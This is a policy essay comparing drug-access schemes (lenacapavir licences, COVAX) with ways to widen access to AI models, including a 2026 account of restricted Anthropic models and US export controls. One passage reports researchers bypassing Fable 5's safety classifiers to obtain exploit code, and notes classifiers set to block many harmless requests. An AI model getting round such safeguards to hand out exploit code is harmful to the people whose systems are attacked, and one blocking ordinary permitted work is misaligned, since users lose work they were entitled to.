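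Even with free licences and donor support, 25 months passed between the signing and the first generic delivery. Until then Gilead was the only supplier, selling at no profit and at an undisclosed price to a programme run with the Global Fund and the American government. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026) reports that by July nine African countries had received 191,620 doses, about 14% of what they planned to give in 2026, and nearly 66,000 people had started. Eswatini set aside 10,000 doses for people due a repeat injection, which left fewer for new users. By early November more than 125,000 people in Africa had started, about 4% of the programme's goal of three million by the end of 2028.

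### The countries left out

Gilead's licence is for poor countries with a lot of HIV. It excludes Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, although all four hosted trials of the drug. Latin American groups complained about this in a statement on the website of Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation. They also object to clauses that they say would block generic supplies even if a government issued a compulsory licence. Make Medicines Affordable, a campaign for cheaper drugs, published an estimate that more than one in four new HIV infections occur in the 26 countries and territories outside the licence.

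In September 2026 Gilead agreed to sell the drug to 14 of these countries through the Pan American Health Organization and promised to work towards local production in Brazil. The press release, which appears in Curaçao Chronicle's *PAHO Opens A New Pathway to Access Lenacapavir For HIV Prevention*, gives no price or volume for the sales and no timetable for local production. In *A pathway is not access* (2026), Make Medicines Affordable and its parent organisation, ITPC, asked whether the deal would create a separate, more expensive market for middle-income countries. The worry is reasonable, since Brazil agreed to pay far more than Egypt did for Gilead's hepatitis C cure.

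Gilead says it has chosen the fastest and most sustainable path for the communities most affected by HIV. A voluntary licence also needs the company's agreement, and Gilead might not have granted one at all if it had been required to include Brazil. But the middle-income countries lose out, much as country B did in the earlier example.

Few drugs get as much attention as lenacapavir. The Access to Medicine Index, which ranks 20 large drug companies, counted six new licensing agreements in 2022 and two in 2024 (Anderson, 2024, *Pharmaceutical Industry’s Medicine Access Efforts Stall in Poor Nations, Watchdog Finds*). These counts are small, and the COVID-19 emergency may have raised the 2022 figure. The Pool signed six agreements from 2023 to 2025, but only two covered medicines from drug companies, and the rest covered vaccines and diagnostic tests.

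Technology transfer is also concentrated. In the 2024 Index, 27 of 47 projects were in India, Brazil or China. Companies that license voluntarily in an emergency, or when campaigners are watching, have no duty to continue afterwards.

### The equivalents in AI

A trained model is a set of files, so an AI developer can transfer its product much more easily than Gilead could. A licensee needs no sterile factory, and with suitable hardware and engineers it could have the model running within days.

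The developer can publish a model's weights for everyone, or give them only to chosen operators, such as a phone company in Kenya or a university network in Peru, under a contract that sets the countries served, the maximum price and the security rules. Anthropic already lets Amazon and Google serve Claude from their data centres, so contracts of this general kind exist, though not with small operators in poor countries. The developer can also keep its newest model closed and publish older ones, as Elon Musk's xAI did in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024.

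| Route | Closest equivalent in medicine | Who can supply the model | Can the developer withdraw it? | Income for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights at launch | A patent holder that lets everyone use its invention | Anyone with the hardware, in any country | No | None directly |
| Licensed local operators | A voluntary licence | Firms named in the contract, in listed countries | Yes, unless a copy has leaked | A royalty, if the contract sets one |
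| Open weights for older models | Patent expiry | Anyone with the hardware, in any country | No | Full income until the release date |

The value of releasing a model openly depends on what people can already download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the gap between open and closed models was six to seven months in October, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by the research group Epoch AI (2026). An American developer that waits a year to publish a model will therefore release something well behind what a Chinese company already gives away.

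Many African developers have already chosen the Chinese models. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) attributes this to affordability, access and control over what they build. Developers pay no fee for each use, and no provider decides how far they may customise the model. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, developers have published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's models. These counts are worldwide and a variant may have few users, so they are weaker evidence about Africa than the choices of individual developers.

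One of these is the Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a model for several languages. It built Sunflower on Qwen but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run, fitted on phones and could be trained on speech as well as text, which helps people who can't read. The developer chose its base model for low running cost and good fit, so American companies could still win such users. The case also shows that a release can be useful without being close to the frontier, if it does something that the leading open models do badly.

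### Objections to open release

Open weights are dependable because the developer cannot take them back, but for the same reason it cannot fully undo its mistakes. If someone finds a dangerous use or a serious flaw a month after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

The best reply is that a release adds little danger if equally capable models are already free to download. That has to hold for each dangerous ability separately. A four-month-old closed model may be no better overall than Kimi but still ahead of every open model at breaking into computers, because the gap between closed and open models is wider there. A developer that relied on overall scores could release a new hacking tool without realising it. The alternative is to license local operators, who can apply the developer's limits on misuse and cut off abusers, although more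 operators mean more places from which somebody could steal the weights.

A second problem is that the licence does not supply computing power. The UN University's rector writes in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an open-source system can remain out of reach because the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere. No AI system has yet met the international standard for a digital public good, which certifies open technology that serves development.

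Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server able to run a large open model rents for $20 an hour, or $14,400 a month. A hospital with 50 users would pay $288 per user each month. An operator that used the same server for 20,000 occasional users would pay 72 cents per user. Open weights therefore help a clinic mainly through a local company, ministry or university that pools demand from many clinics. Several operators can offer the same model, and competition between them will keep the price close to cost. Small models avoid much of the problem because they run on a cheap computer or a phone.

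The last objection is that lost income will mean less research. Drug companies limit the loss by restricting where licensees can sell, so Dr. Reddy's cannot sell its $40 injection in New York. Evidence from HIV suggests that this works. Gilead has licensed HIV drugs for poor countries for years, and it still made $6.2 billion from HIV products in a single quarter, according to Doctors Without Borders' *Gilead continues to rake in huge profits*. The Medicines Patent Pool says it is trying to measure what licences are worth to the companies that grant them, in order to persuade more companies to grant them.

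Open weights cannot be restricted by country in this way, because a bank in London can download them as easily as a clinic in Nairobi. AI developers can limit the lost revenue with a licence that is free in low- and middle-income countries but requires large firms elsewhere to pay. Many small users would ignore the licence, but a bank with lawyers and auditors probably would not. A developer also loses less revenue by releasing a model that customers are already leaving for its successor, though some customers will always be satisfied with the older model and will stop paying for newer ones.

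### When to release a model

A developer could commit to publishing the weights of each general model six months after launch. They would be free to use in low- and middle-income countries, but large companies in high-income countries would have to pay until the model was a year old. After that, it would be free everywhere.

On Raschka's figures, a model that was the best in the world at launch would be about level with Ergo and about three months behind Kimi after six months. It would then give developers in Uganda or Brazil a serious alternative to the Chinese models, though not a better one for most uses. After a year it would be about nine months behind Kimi, and few people would want it for general work. If the gap narrows, the developer should shorten the delay.

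The cost depends on how quickly income from a model fades. Suppose it halves every three months, and large firms in rich countries provide 80% of it. If the developer published the weights for everyone after six months and nobody paid from then on, it would lose a quarter of the model's lifetime income. Under the rule, it would lose 20% of its income between months six and twelve and all of it after that, or about 10% of the lifetime total. Leakage and lost sales of newer models would raise the figure. A company that cannot afford that could wait longer before releasing its largest models and publish smaller ones sooner. Models for languages with little commercial value should be open from the first day, because they bring in almost nothing and seldom add much danger.

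The developer should withhold a model's weights only if the model would help someone do serious harm in a way that no downloadable model already can. It should publish the reason and test again every six months, since open models may catch up. In the meantime, it should license vetted operators to serve the model in low- and middle-income countries, with a royalty no higher than the developer's own costs. The licences should cover all of those countries, so that a country like Brazil does not have to negotiate alone, and the terms should be public.

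When the developer launches a model, it should announce when others will get the files and on what terms. Gilead signed its licences eight months before the FDA approved lenacapavir, and Dr. Reddy's, one of the licensees, needed all of that time. An operator in Nairobi also needs time to rent servers, train staff and find customers before the files arrive.

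## Sharing out a scarce supply, as COVAX tried to

Licences and open models add supply slowly. African countries had to share whatever lenacapavir Gilead could spare until the first generic version reached Zambia, and a developer that runs short of chips has to ration them in much the same way. COVAX, the COVID-19 vaccine scheme, was the largest attempt to divide a scarce product fairly between countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but had delivered only almost that many when it closed two years later.

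### The design

Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, which funds the development of new vaccines, launched COVAX in April 2020. It eventually had 193 participants. The richer ones paid for their own doses, while donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries. By pooling their orders, members hoped to bargain as one large customer and to spread their risk across many experimental vaccines, some of which would probably fail. COVAX was a backup for rich countries that already had their own contracts, but many poor countries had no other realistic supplier.

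Under WHO's allocation rule, each country would first receive doses in proportion to its population until every country had enough for 20% of its people, roughly the health workers, older people and others at highest risk. Only then would allocators consider how badly the virus threatened each country. Critics, including the philosophers who proposed the Fair Priority Model, wanted need considered from the first dose. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on patents and access to medicines, objected to what it called a "stark difference in treatment" between countries that paid for their own doses and those that relied on donors. Some self-financing countries held options on enough vaccine for half their people, and COVAX did not make clear until September 2021 how these options fitted with the 20% limit.

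### What happened

Rich governments bought vaccines first. In August 2020 COVAX had a contract with only one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. By then the United States had signed deals with at least six developers for 800 million doses, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023). Gavi's board commissioned this evaluation, which draws on documents, interviews and six country studies. Britain ordered more than five doses for each resident. COVAX signed its second contract, with AstraZeneca, in December, when rich countries were starting to vaccinate.

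The first deliveries were still fast compared with those of earlier vaccines, which had usually taken years to reach poor countries. COVAX's first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, within 80 days of the first vaccinations in rich countries (Gavi, *Report to the Board*, 2021). Six weeks later COVAX had sent 38 million doses to 100 countries.

Then India, facing a deadly second wave, halted vaccine exports in April. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute for 64% of the doses in its first three rounds of allocation. Gavi had also paid the institute $300 million in advance, half the price of 200 million doses, so it could build extra capacity for poorer countries. Most of the institute's output that year stayed in India. Those doses protected people in a lower-middle-income country, so the ban mostly moved vaccine from some poor people to others. Many people also blamed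 the United States for holding back exports of ingredients that manufacturers elsewhere needed.

In June 2021 Gavi reported deals for 2.155 billion doses that year, more than the target. By the end of December COVAX had delivered 957 million, most of them in the last few months. It had planned to send 950 million to donor-funded countries and the same number to self-financing ones. The donor-funded countries received 833 million and the self-financing ones about 110 million.

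Donations made up about half of the 2021 supply. COVAX's designers had deliberately left donations out of the plan, because the world had relied entirely on rich countries' surplus doses in the 2009 flu pandemic and the results were poor. So COVAX had no procedures for handling donated doses when it needed them. Some arrived so close to their expiry date that countries refused them. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which the agencies behind COVAX commissioned, reports that officials in Indonesia sent vaccine that was about to expire mainly to areas near Jakarta, where people could use it in time, and remote regions lost out. Supply became more predictable after the United States arranged for Pfizer to make doses specifically for COVAX, 500 million at first and later a billion.

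By 2022 demand had fallen and COVAX had too much vaccine. Gavi renegotiated its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion, but 9% of COVAX's doses still went to waste before they reached any country.

### Coverage and lives saved

COVAX mattered most in the poorest countries, but it didn't close the gap between them and other countries. The table combines figures from both evaluations. The vaccination rates run to 2023 and include only the countries that reported data.

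| Income group | COVAX's share of vaccine received in 2021 | Health workers fully vaccinated | Older adults fully vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.3% | At least 89% | 95% |
| Upper-middle | About 2% in self-financing countries | At least 89% | More than 75% |
| Lower-middle | 38%, excluding India | At least 89% | More than 75% |
| Low | 79% | 66% | 39% |

At the end of 2021, 9% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose. Two years later the figure was 36%.

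COVAX's supporters most often quote an estimate from an Imperial College London model, commissioned by Gavi, that COVAX's doses prevented 2.7 million deaths in the donor-funded countries by the end of 2022, out of 13.3 million prevented there by all vaccines. By the end of 2021, COVAX's doses had prevented only 857,000. Donors gave 47% of the doses that COVAX shipped over its lifetime and would probably have sent some of them to poor countries without it, so COVAX's additional effect was probably smaller than 2.7 million. RTI International planned a study to model COVAX's impact but dropped it, and neither evaluation had a comparison group of countries without COVAX.

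RTI International cites a model by Wells and Galvani in which 156,900 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 20% of its population before any country went further. With a 40% threshold, the figure rises to 599,300. Moore and colleagues estimate that full sharing would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. The two models make different assumptions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 20% target was low, because perfect compliance with COVAX's first-phase rule would have prevented only about an eighth as many deaths as full sharing.

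### Why COVAX fell short

COVAX's allocation rule caused some of its failure. In the first six rounds, which covered almost 500 million doses, allocators ignored vaccine that countries had obtained elsewhere. They assigned Britain 270,000 doses for the spring of 2021, although it had given a first dose to about 20% of its people by February and would reach 60% by June. From September they favoured countries with low coverage, and several of Cooper and colleagues' interviewees thought they should have done so sooner. But equal shares per person already sent most doses to poorer countries, where most of the world's people live. If COVAX had diverted every dose that went to self-financing countries in 2021, the donor-funded ones would have received only 13% more, so the rule mattered far less than the billion doses that never arrived.

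COVAX's delays did more harm than its allocation formula. Vaccines are most useful early in an epidemic, when few people are immune and many want them. In Senegal, COVAX's doses arrived after demand had fallen. Funding to distribute and administer the doses was late too. Gavi approved its main package, $775 million, in June 2021, four months after the first shipment to Ghana, and countries had received little of it by the end of the year.

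It is less clear that a lack of money for vaccines held COVAX back. By the end of 2021 donors had pledged $10.1 billion, more than COVAX had asked for. But fundraising for the poorer countries began only in July 2020, and Gavi could not sign binding contracts without money to back them. Some senior insiders told Cooper and colleagues that a shortage of cash had never held up a finished deal, while others said it had. The evaluators doubted that COVAX could have outbid rich countries even if the money had come sooner.

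COVAX's low prices may have hurt it. It paid an estimated $6.75 a dose for Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid an average of $20.85. Several interviewees believed that manufacturers had served COVAX last because it paid the least. No manufacturer has admitted this, and the evaluators found no decisive evidence of it. AI developers that offer some countries a discount could have the same incentive, because a company loses least by neglecting the customers who pay least.

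COVAX also could do little to enforce its contracts. Most of them gave only indicative delivery dates, and outsiders could not see in what order a manufacturer was filling its orders. The European Union took AstraZeneca to court over late deliveries, but COVAX had much less leverage, and Gavi chose to restrain its public criticism of companies and governments whose conduct undermined equal access.

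An AI developer is in a stronger position than COVAX was. COVAX had to persuade manufacturers to sell it vaccines, whereas a developer, like Pfizer or AstraZeneca, decides who gets its product and in what order. It can promise poorer countries early access without having to outbid other buyers, but it has to make that promise before it sells the access to someone else.

### Reserving supply in advance

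In an advance purchase agreement, a buyer commits to pay for a product that isn't ready yet, in return for a claim on one manufacturer's output. If the buyer pays some of the money up front, as Gavi did with the Serum Institute, it may also get a factory built.

An advance market commitment is a guarantee open to any qualified manufacturer. Donors put $1.5 billion into the one that helped to bring in the Serum Institute's $2 pneumococcal vaccine. Such a guarantee doesn't reserve early supply for anyone, and it is slow to set up. The legal arrangements for the pneumococcal fund alone took years, so Gavi reasonably decided not to repeat the process in the middle of a pandemic. COVAX kept the name, but its "advance market commitment" was a fund for donors' contributions.

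On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved a more direct method in the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Under Article 12, manufacturers that take part would sign contracts with WHO before a pandemic begins. Once one starts, they would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produce them. They would donate at least 10% of production and sell WHO the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. In return, they would get access to samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. With a share of current production, part of it donated, WHO wouldn't have to wait for rich countries' orders to be filled or raise the money for every dose during the emergency. A government could still block exports, as India did.

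The agreement can't open for signature until countries agree on an annex that sets out how the sharing system will work, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still debating which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and to whom its advisory group should report. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says the new goal is to finish the annex by the Assembly of May 2027, seven years after COVID-19 became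 a pandemic.

### Rationing computing power

AI developers already ration access, mostly by price. They set higher usage caps on more expensive plans and release new products in waves. OpenAI was short of chips when it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it started with subscribers who paid $200 a month and added those who paid $20 about a week later. A month after the launch, it postponed its new image generator for free users because demand was so high. Large customers can avoid the queue by buying capacity in advance. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell "provisioned throughput", which guarantees a set amount of a model's capacity for a fixed period.

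Together, these practices put poor countries last, even though none of them is a policy about countries. A cap can be the same in London and Lilongwe, but fewer people in Lilongwe can afford the plan. When companies release products to the highest payers first, most of the people who get access last live in poorer countries.

Selling capacity in advance has a larger and less visible effect. Suppose a developer expects to have 100 units of capacity and promises 60 to large customers, leaving 40 for everyone else. If a data centre opens late and the developer has only 80 units, the large customers still receive their 60. The 20% shortage cuts everyone else's supply by half, from 40 units to 20. Even the fairest rule can then divide only those 20 units, much as COVAX could divide only the doses that rich governments had not already bought.

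Poorer countries could also buy guaranteed capacity together in advance. With a donor's help, several health ministries could sign one contract and get the terms of a large customer. In the short run this would only move them up the queue, because the number of chips is fixed. Over a year or two, money paid in advance could help finance new data centres. A purchase guarantee open to any developer would be better for products that nobody is building, such as a reliable medical assistant in a language with few speakers.

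### A reserve for poorer countries

A developer could set aside 10% of the computing power it uses to serve customers without waiting for these buyers to organise. This is the same share that the Pandemic Agreement would have manufacturers donate. The developer should reserve this capacity before it signs contracts with large customers, so that the reserve has the same legal priority as their orders.

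The reserve's size matters less than who may use it. If every user in a low- or middle-income country qualified, existing subscribers in India and Brazil might account for the whole reserve on the first day, and the promise would change nothing. The developer should therefore keep it for users in low-income countries, and for public clinics, schools, universities and small local developers in middle-income ones. The reserve should also not shrink when the developer moves chips from serving customers to training its next model. The developer could promise 10% of current serving capacity or the amount reserved in the previous quarter, whichever is larger.

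The two-country pricing example gives an idea of what a reserve for poor countries would cost. When the company had room for only 37.5 million users, it sold every place in the rich country. A 10% reserve would give the poor country 3.75 million places. If the company sold them at the marginal cost of $1 a month, its monthly profit before training costs would fall from $431 million to $413 million, or about 4%. The loss is less than 10% because the company has fewer places to sell in the rich country and can raise the price there from $12.50 to $13.25. Subscribers in the rich country would therefore pay part of the cost, and the developer should say so openly.

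The cost also depends on the time of day. A nine-to-five working day in Nairobi runs from one to nine in the morning in New York in winter. Clinics in East Africa and India would do much of their work while American offices were closed and chips were easier to spare. Peru would not benefit, because its working day coincides with New York's, and African demand would still overlap with Europe's.

An outside committee should divide the reserve, just as it should choose the districts that get free access. COVAX was right to let WHO set the principles, but its procedures became too complicated. Its staff ran 14 rounds of allocation, no two in the same way, and made 13 further adjustments. Outsiders called the formula a "black box". Donors and industry had also shaped the original design with little involvement from poorer countries, and this later contributed to distrust. Most of the committee's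 members should therefore come from eligible countries, and it should use a simple published formula. Each country's share should depend on its population and fall if it already has good access through other suppliers. COVAX took nine months to start counting the vaccines that countries got from other sources.

The committee should also settle the legal terms in advance. COVAX had a reserve, the Humanitarian Buffer, for refugees and other people whom national campaigns might miss. It planned to supply 50 million doses through this reserve but delivered about 2.5 million, to Iran and Uganda. One obstacle was deciding who would be liable if a vaccine harmed someone. Cooper and colleagues recommend settling this before the next pandemic without passing the risk to aid agencies. An AI company and a hospital would similarly need to agree on who is responsible when a triage tool gives bad advice.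 A standard contract, ready before any shortage, would spare each clinic a separate negotiation.

The reserve should be available from the day a model launches, so that eligible users get a tenth of the first week's capacity while paying customers are still waiting their turn. It should stay intact when the developer lowers other users' limits. Recipients also need advance notice of their allocations. COVAX wanted to give countries three months' notice but often couldn't, and Vietnam's health ministry struggled to plan its vaccination campaign between March and August 2021 because it did not know how many doses were coming, or when. The developer should also run the reserve from data centres in more than one country, since COVAX lost most of its early supply because of a single government's decision.

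Unused computing capacity can't be stored for months the way vaccine can. The developer should therefore sell it immediately to customers who accept that their work may be interrupted, and return it when a clinic needs it. But the developer would then earn more when clinics left the reserve unused, so it would have little reason to help a rural clinic get connected. To remove that incentive, the developer should put the proceeds into a fund for connections, training and translation in the eligible countries.

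The fund would also help countries use what they receive, which was a problem for COVAX. By the end of 2021, it had delivered enough vaccine to low-income countries to give 22% of their people a first dose, but fewer than half that many had received one. If a country uses little of its share for six months, the committee could lend the rest to its neighbours, and the country should get it back as soon as it is ready. The developer should not count spare capacity offered at a few days' notice towards the 10%, because a clinic can do as little with it as Indonesia's remote regions could with vaccine that was about to expire.

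## When security or a government limits who may have access

Reserving chips for a clinic doesn't help if the clinic isn't allowed to use the model. Developers deny people access when they think a model is too dangerous for general use, or when a government orders them to. In 2026, both happened to closely related Anthropic models within about ten weeks.

### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and chose not to release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before criminals had an equally good tool. Each organisation first had to meet security requirements, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure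 operators in 15 countries* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, in industries such as power and health care (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also due to join (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). Anthropic did not name the organisations, but a Financial Times report, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, listed 14 of the countries. They are India and 13 rich countries, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

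A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

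On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving both models to foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality. It therefore cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

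On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, along with their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users around the world got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised the American government earlier access to its most capable models. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign Glasswing partners, and it didn't mention them when it announced on 1 July that it had restored both models.

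OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only for a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later.

### What the government required

Accounts differ on how much of this the government compelled. In the Carnegie Endowment article *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) writes that the United States "revoked foreign access" to Anthropic's models and "barred" OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly.

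This is right in effect for Anthropic, but legally the restriction was a licence requirement. The letter, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to apply for a licence before giving the models to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic could in principle have applied for exceptions, but an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which could take weeks. The requirement therefore shut out foreigners, and everyone else lost access too because Anthropic could not identify which users were foreign.

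OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, according to Adam Conner's Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). But the request came two weeks after the government had shown what could happen to a company that refused one. Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Conner argues that the government created a licensing system anyway.

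Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That risk does not explain why the order covered a hospital in Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for applying these powers to every foreign person regardless of country or use.

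It is also doubtful whether the powers apply to a chatbot at all. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting a foreigner use cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything. If the government's reading stands, it will be able to cut off any foreign user of any American model with a private letter.

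Critics also questioned the government's motive. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported speculation that the government was targeting the company. Conner, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the order may have been legitimate. Just Security asked the Commerce Department to disclose the threat and the steps that would end the restriction.

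The rules have become no clearer since. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The open questions listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A health ministry in Nairobi therefore can't know whether it will get the next American model on launch day.

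### Places and firms that developers never serve

Other exclusions have no end date. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini API all excluded mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

The law explains only some of the limits on access. American embargoes forbid most business with Iran, Cuba and North Korea, although the Treasury allows some internet services that help ordinary Iranians and Cubans communicate. A company would need lawyers to determine whether a chatbot qualifies, and it has little commercial reason to pay for that advice. Sanctions on Russia cover many banks and firms, and some business software, but not every service to every Russian. Before June 2026, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not stop companies from offering chatbots there. The Chinese government requires approval for generative AI services offered to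 the public on the mainland.

Anthropic went further in September 2025, announcing that it would refuse any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, wherever the firm operates. It argued that Chinese law can force companies to hand over data and help the intelligence services. That is a reasonable concern about an engineering firm in Shenzhen, but the rule would also cover a Chinese-owned phone company in Zambia that wanted to build a health line for its customers, who have no say in who owns the network.

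Anthropic's 2025 list also omitted some very poor countries, including Afghanistan and Somalia, where American sanctions target named groups and people but don't forbid trade with the whole country. The most likely reason is that checking customers there costs more than they would pay. A company that has promised to benefit everyone should state that reason, because otherwise outsiders will assume that the law required the omission.

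| People without access | What the law required | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Users in Iran, Cuba and North Korea | A ban on most services, with exceptions for some internet tools | To serve nobody there |
| Users in Russia | A ban on dealing with sanctioned firms and banks, and limits on some software | To serve nobody there |
| Users in mainland China and Hong Kong | No American ban on chatbots before June 2026; Chinese approval on the mainland | To serve nobody there |
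| Firms elsewhere with majority owners in those places | No general ban | Anthropic refuses them |
| Organisations outside Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic chose the partners |
| Foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A licence | Anthropic complied |
| American users of the same models, June 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic cut them off because it could not tell them apart |
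| The public waiting for GPT-5.6 | Nothing binding; the government made a request | OpenAI agreed |

### The arguments for and against restriction

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If everyone got such a model on the same day, attackers could use it at once, while a power company would need weeks or months to fix the flaws the model found. Giving defenders a head start is therefore a good reason for a developer to limit access to a capability.

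Fable 5 shows how narrow a limit on access can be. When its classifiers block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so users lose only one ability in one conversation. But Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, and the new classifier interrupts ordinary coding more often. Even so, a programmer in Lagos with Fable 5 is far better off than one with no access.

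The June order withheld the whole model from people because of their nationality. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a blunt tool for the purpose. It isn't clear that the order kept much from attackers. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. It also says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

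The government still had some reason to worry. Amazon's researchers had found a bypass within days of the launch, and Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who had just seen one bypass could not know how many others there were. That uncertainty justifies a short pause while experts look at the evidence, but it is a weaker argument for an open-ended order covering the citizens of every other country.

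The main objection to restricting access concerns the people it excludes. Attackers work across borders, so a hospital in Accra faces the same criminals as one in Ohio. Winter-Levy describes governments that fear they will miss the benefits of advanced AI but still suffer the worst of its harms. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the same fear among middle powers, countries with some international influence but no frontier models of their own.

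How much a country loses by not having access depends partly on the software it uses. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, computers in Ghana can get the fix too. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a Ghanaian hospital that installs updates months late may be more exposed than before. And unless a local organisation has access, probably nobody is using the model to check the billing program that a Ghanaian firm wrote for that hospital.

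The head start is also short. Epoch AI estimates that anyone can download a comparable tool six or seven months later. A country whose defenders never got access during those months will face the attacks without having had a chance to prepare. Who joins a programme like Glasswing, and how soon, therefore matters more to Ghana than when the public gets the model.

### Four futures for middle powers

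Winter-Levy sorts the possibilities by how fast the best models improve and by the "frontier premium", the gap between those models and open or cheap alternatives. The four combinations are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and one or a few companies pull far ahead. Others cannot copy their systems, partly because these companies have found ways to stop distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has both a motive and the means to restrict access to the best systems. Allied governments may negotiate access for their own agencies, but the public gets much less. Some countries could protect themselves by controlling something that the AI industry needs, as Taiwan does with chips.

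The other three labels cover the remaining combinations of speed and gap. Tiered Access suits slow progress with a large gap, where the best models stay scarce but countries have more time to bargain for them. Transform or Die suits fast progress with a small gap, where nearly everyone can get a strong model but countries that are slow to reorganise their economies fall behind. Adopt for Advantage suits slow progress with a small gap, where the winners are the countries that put ordinary tools to good use.

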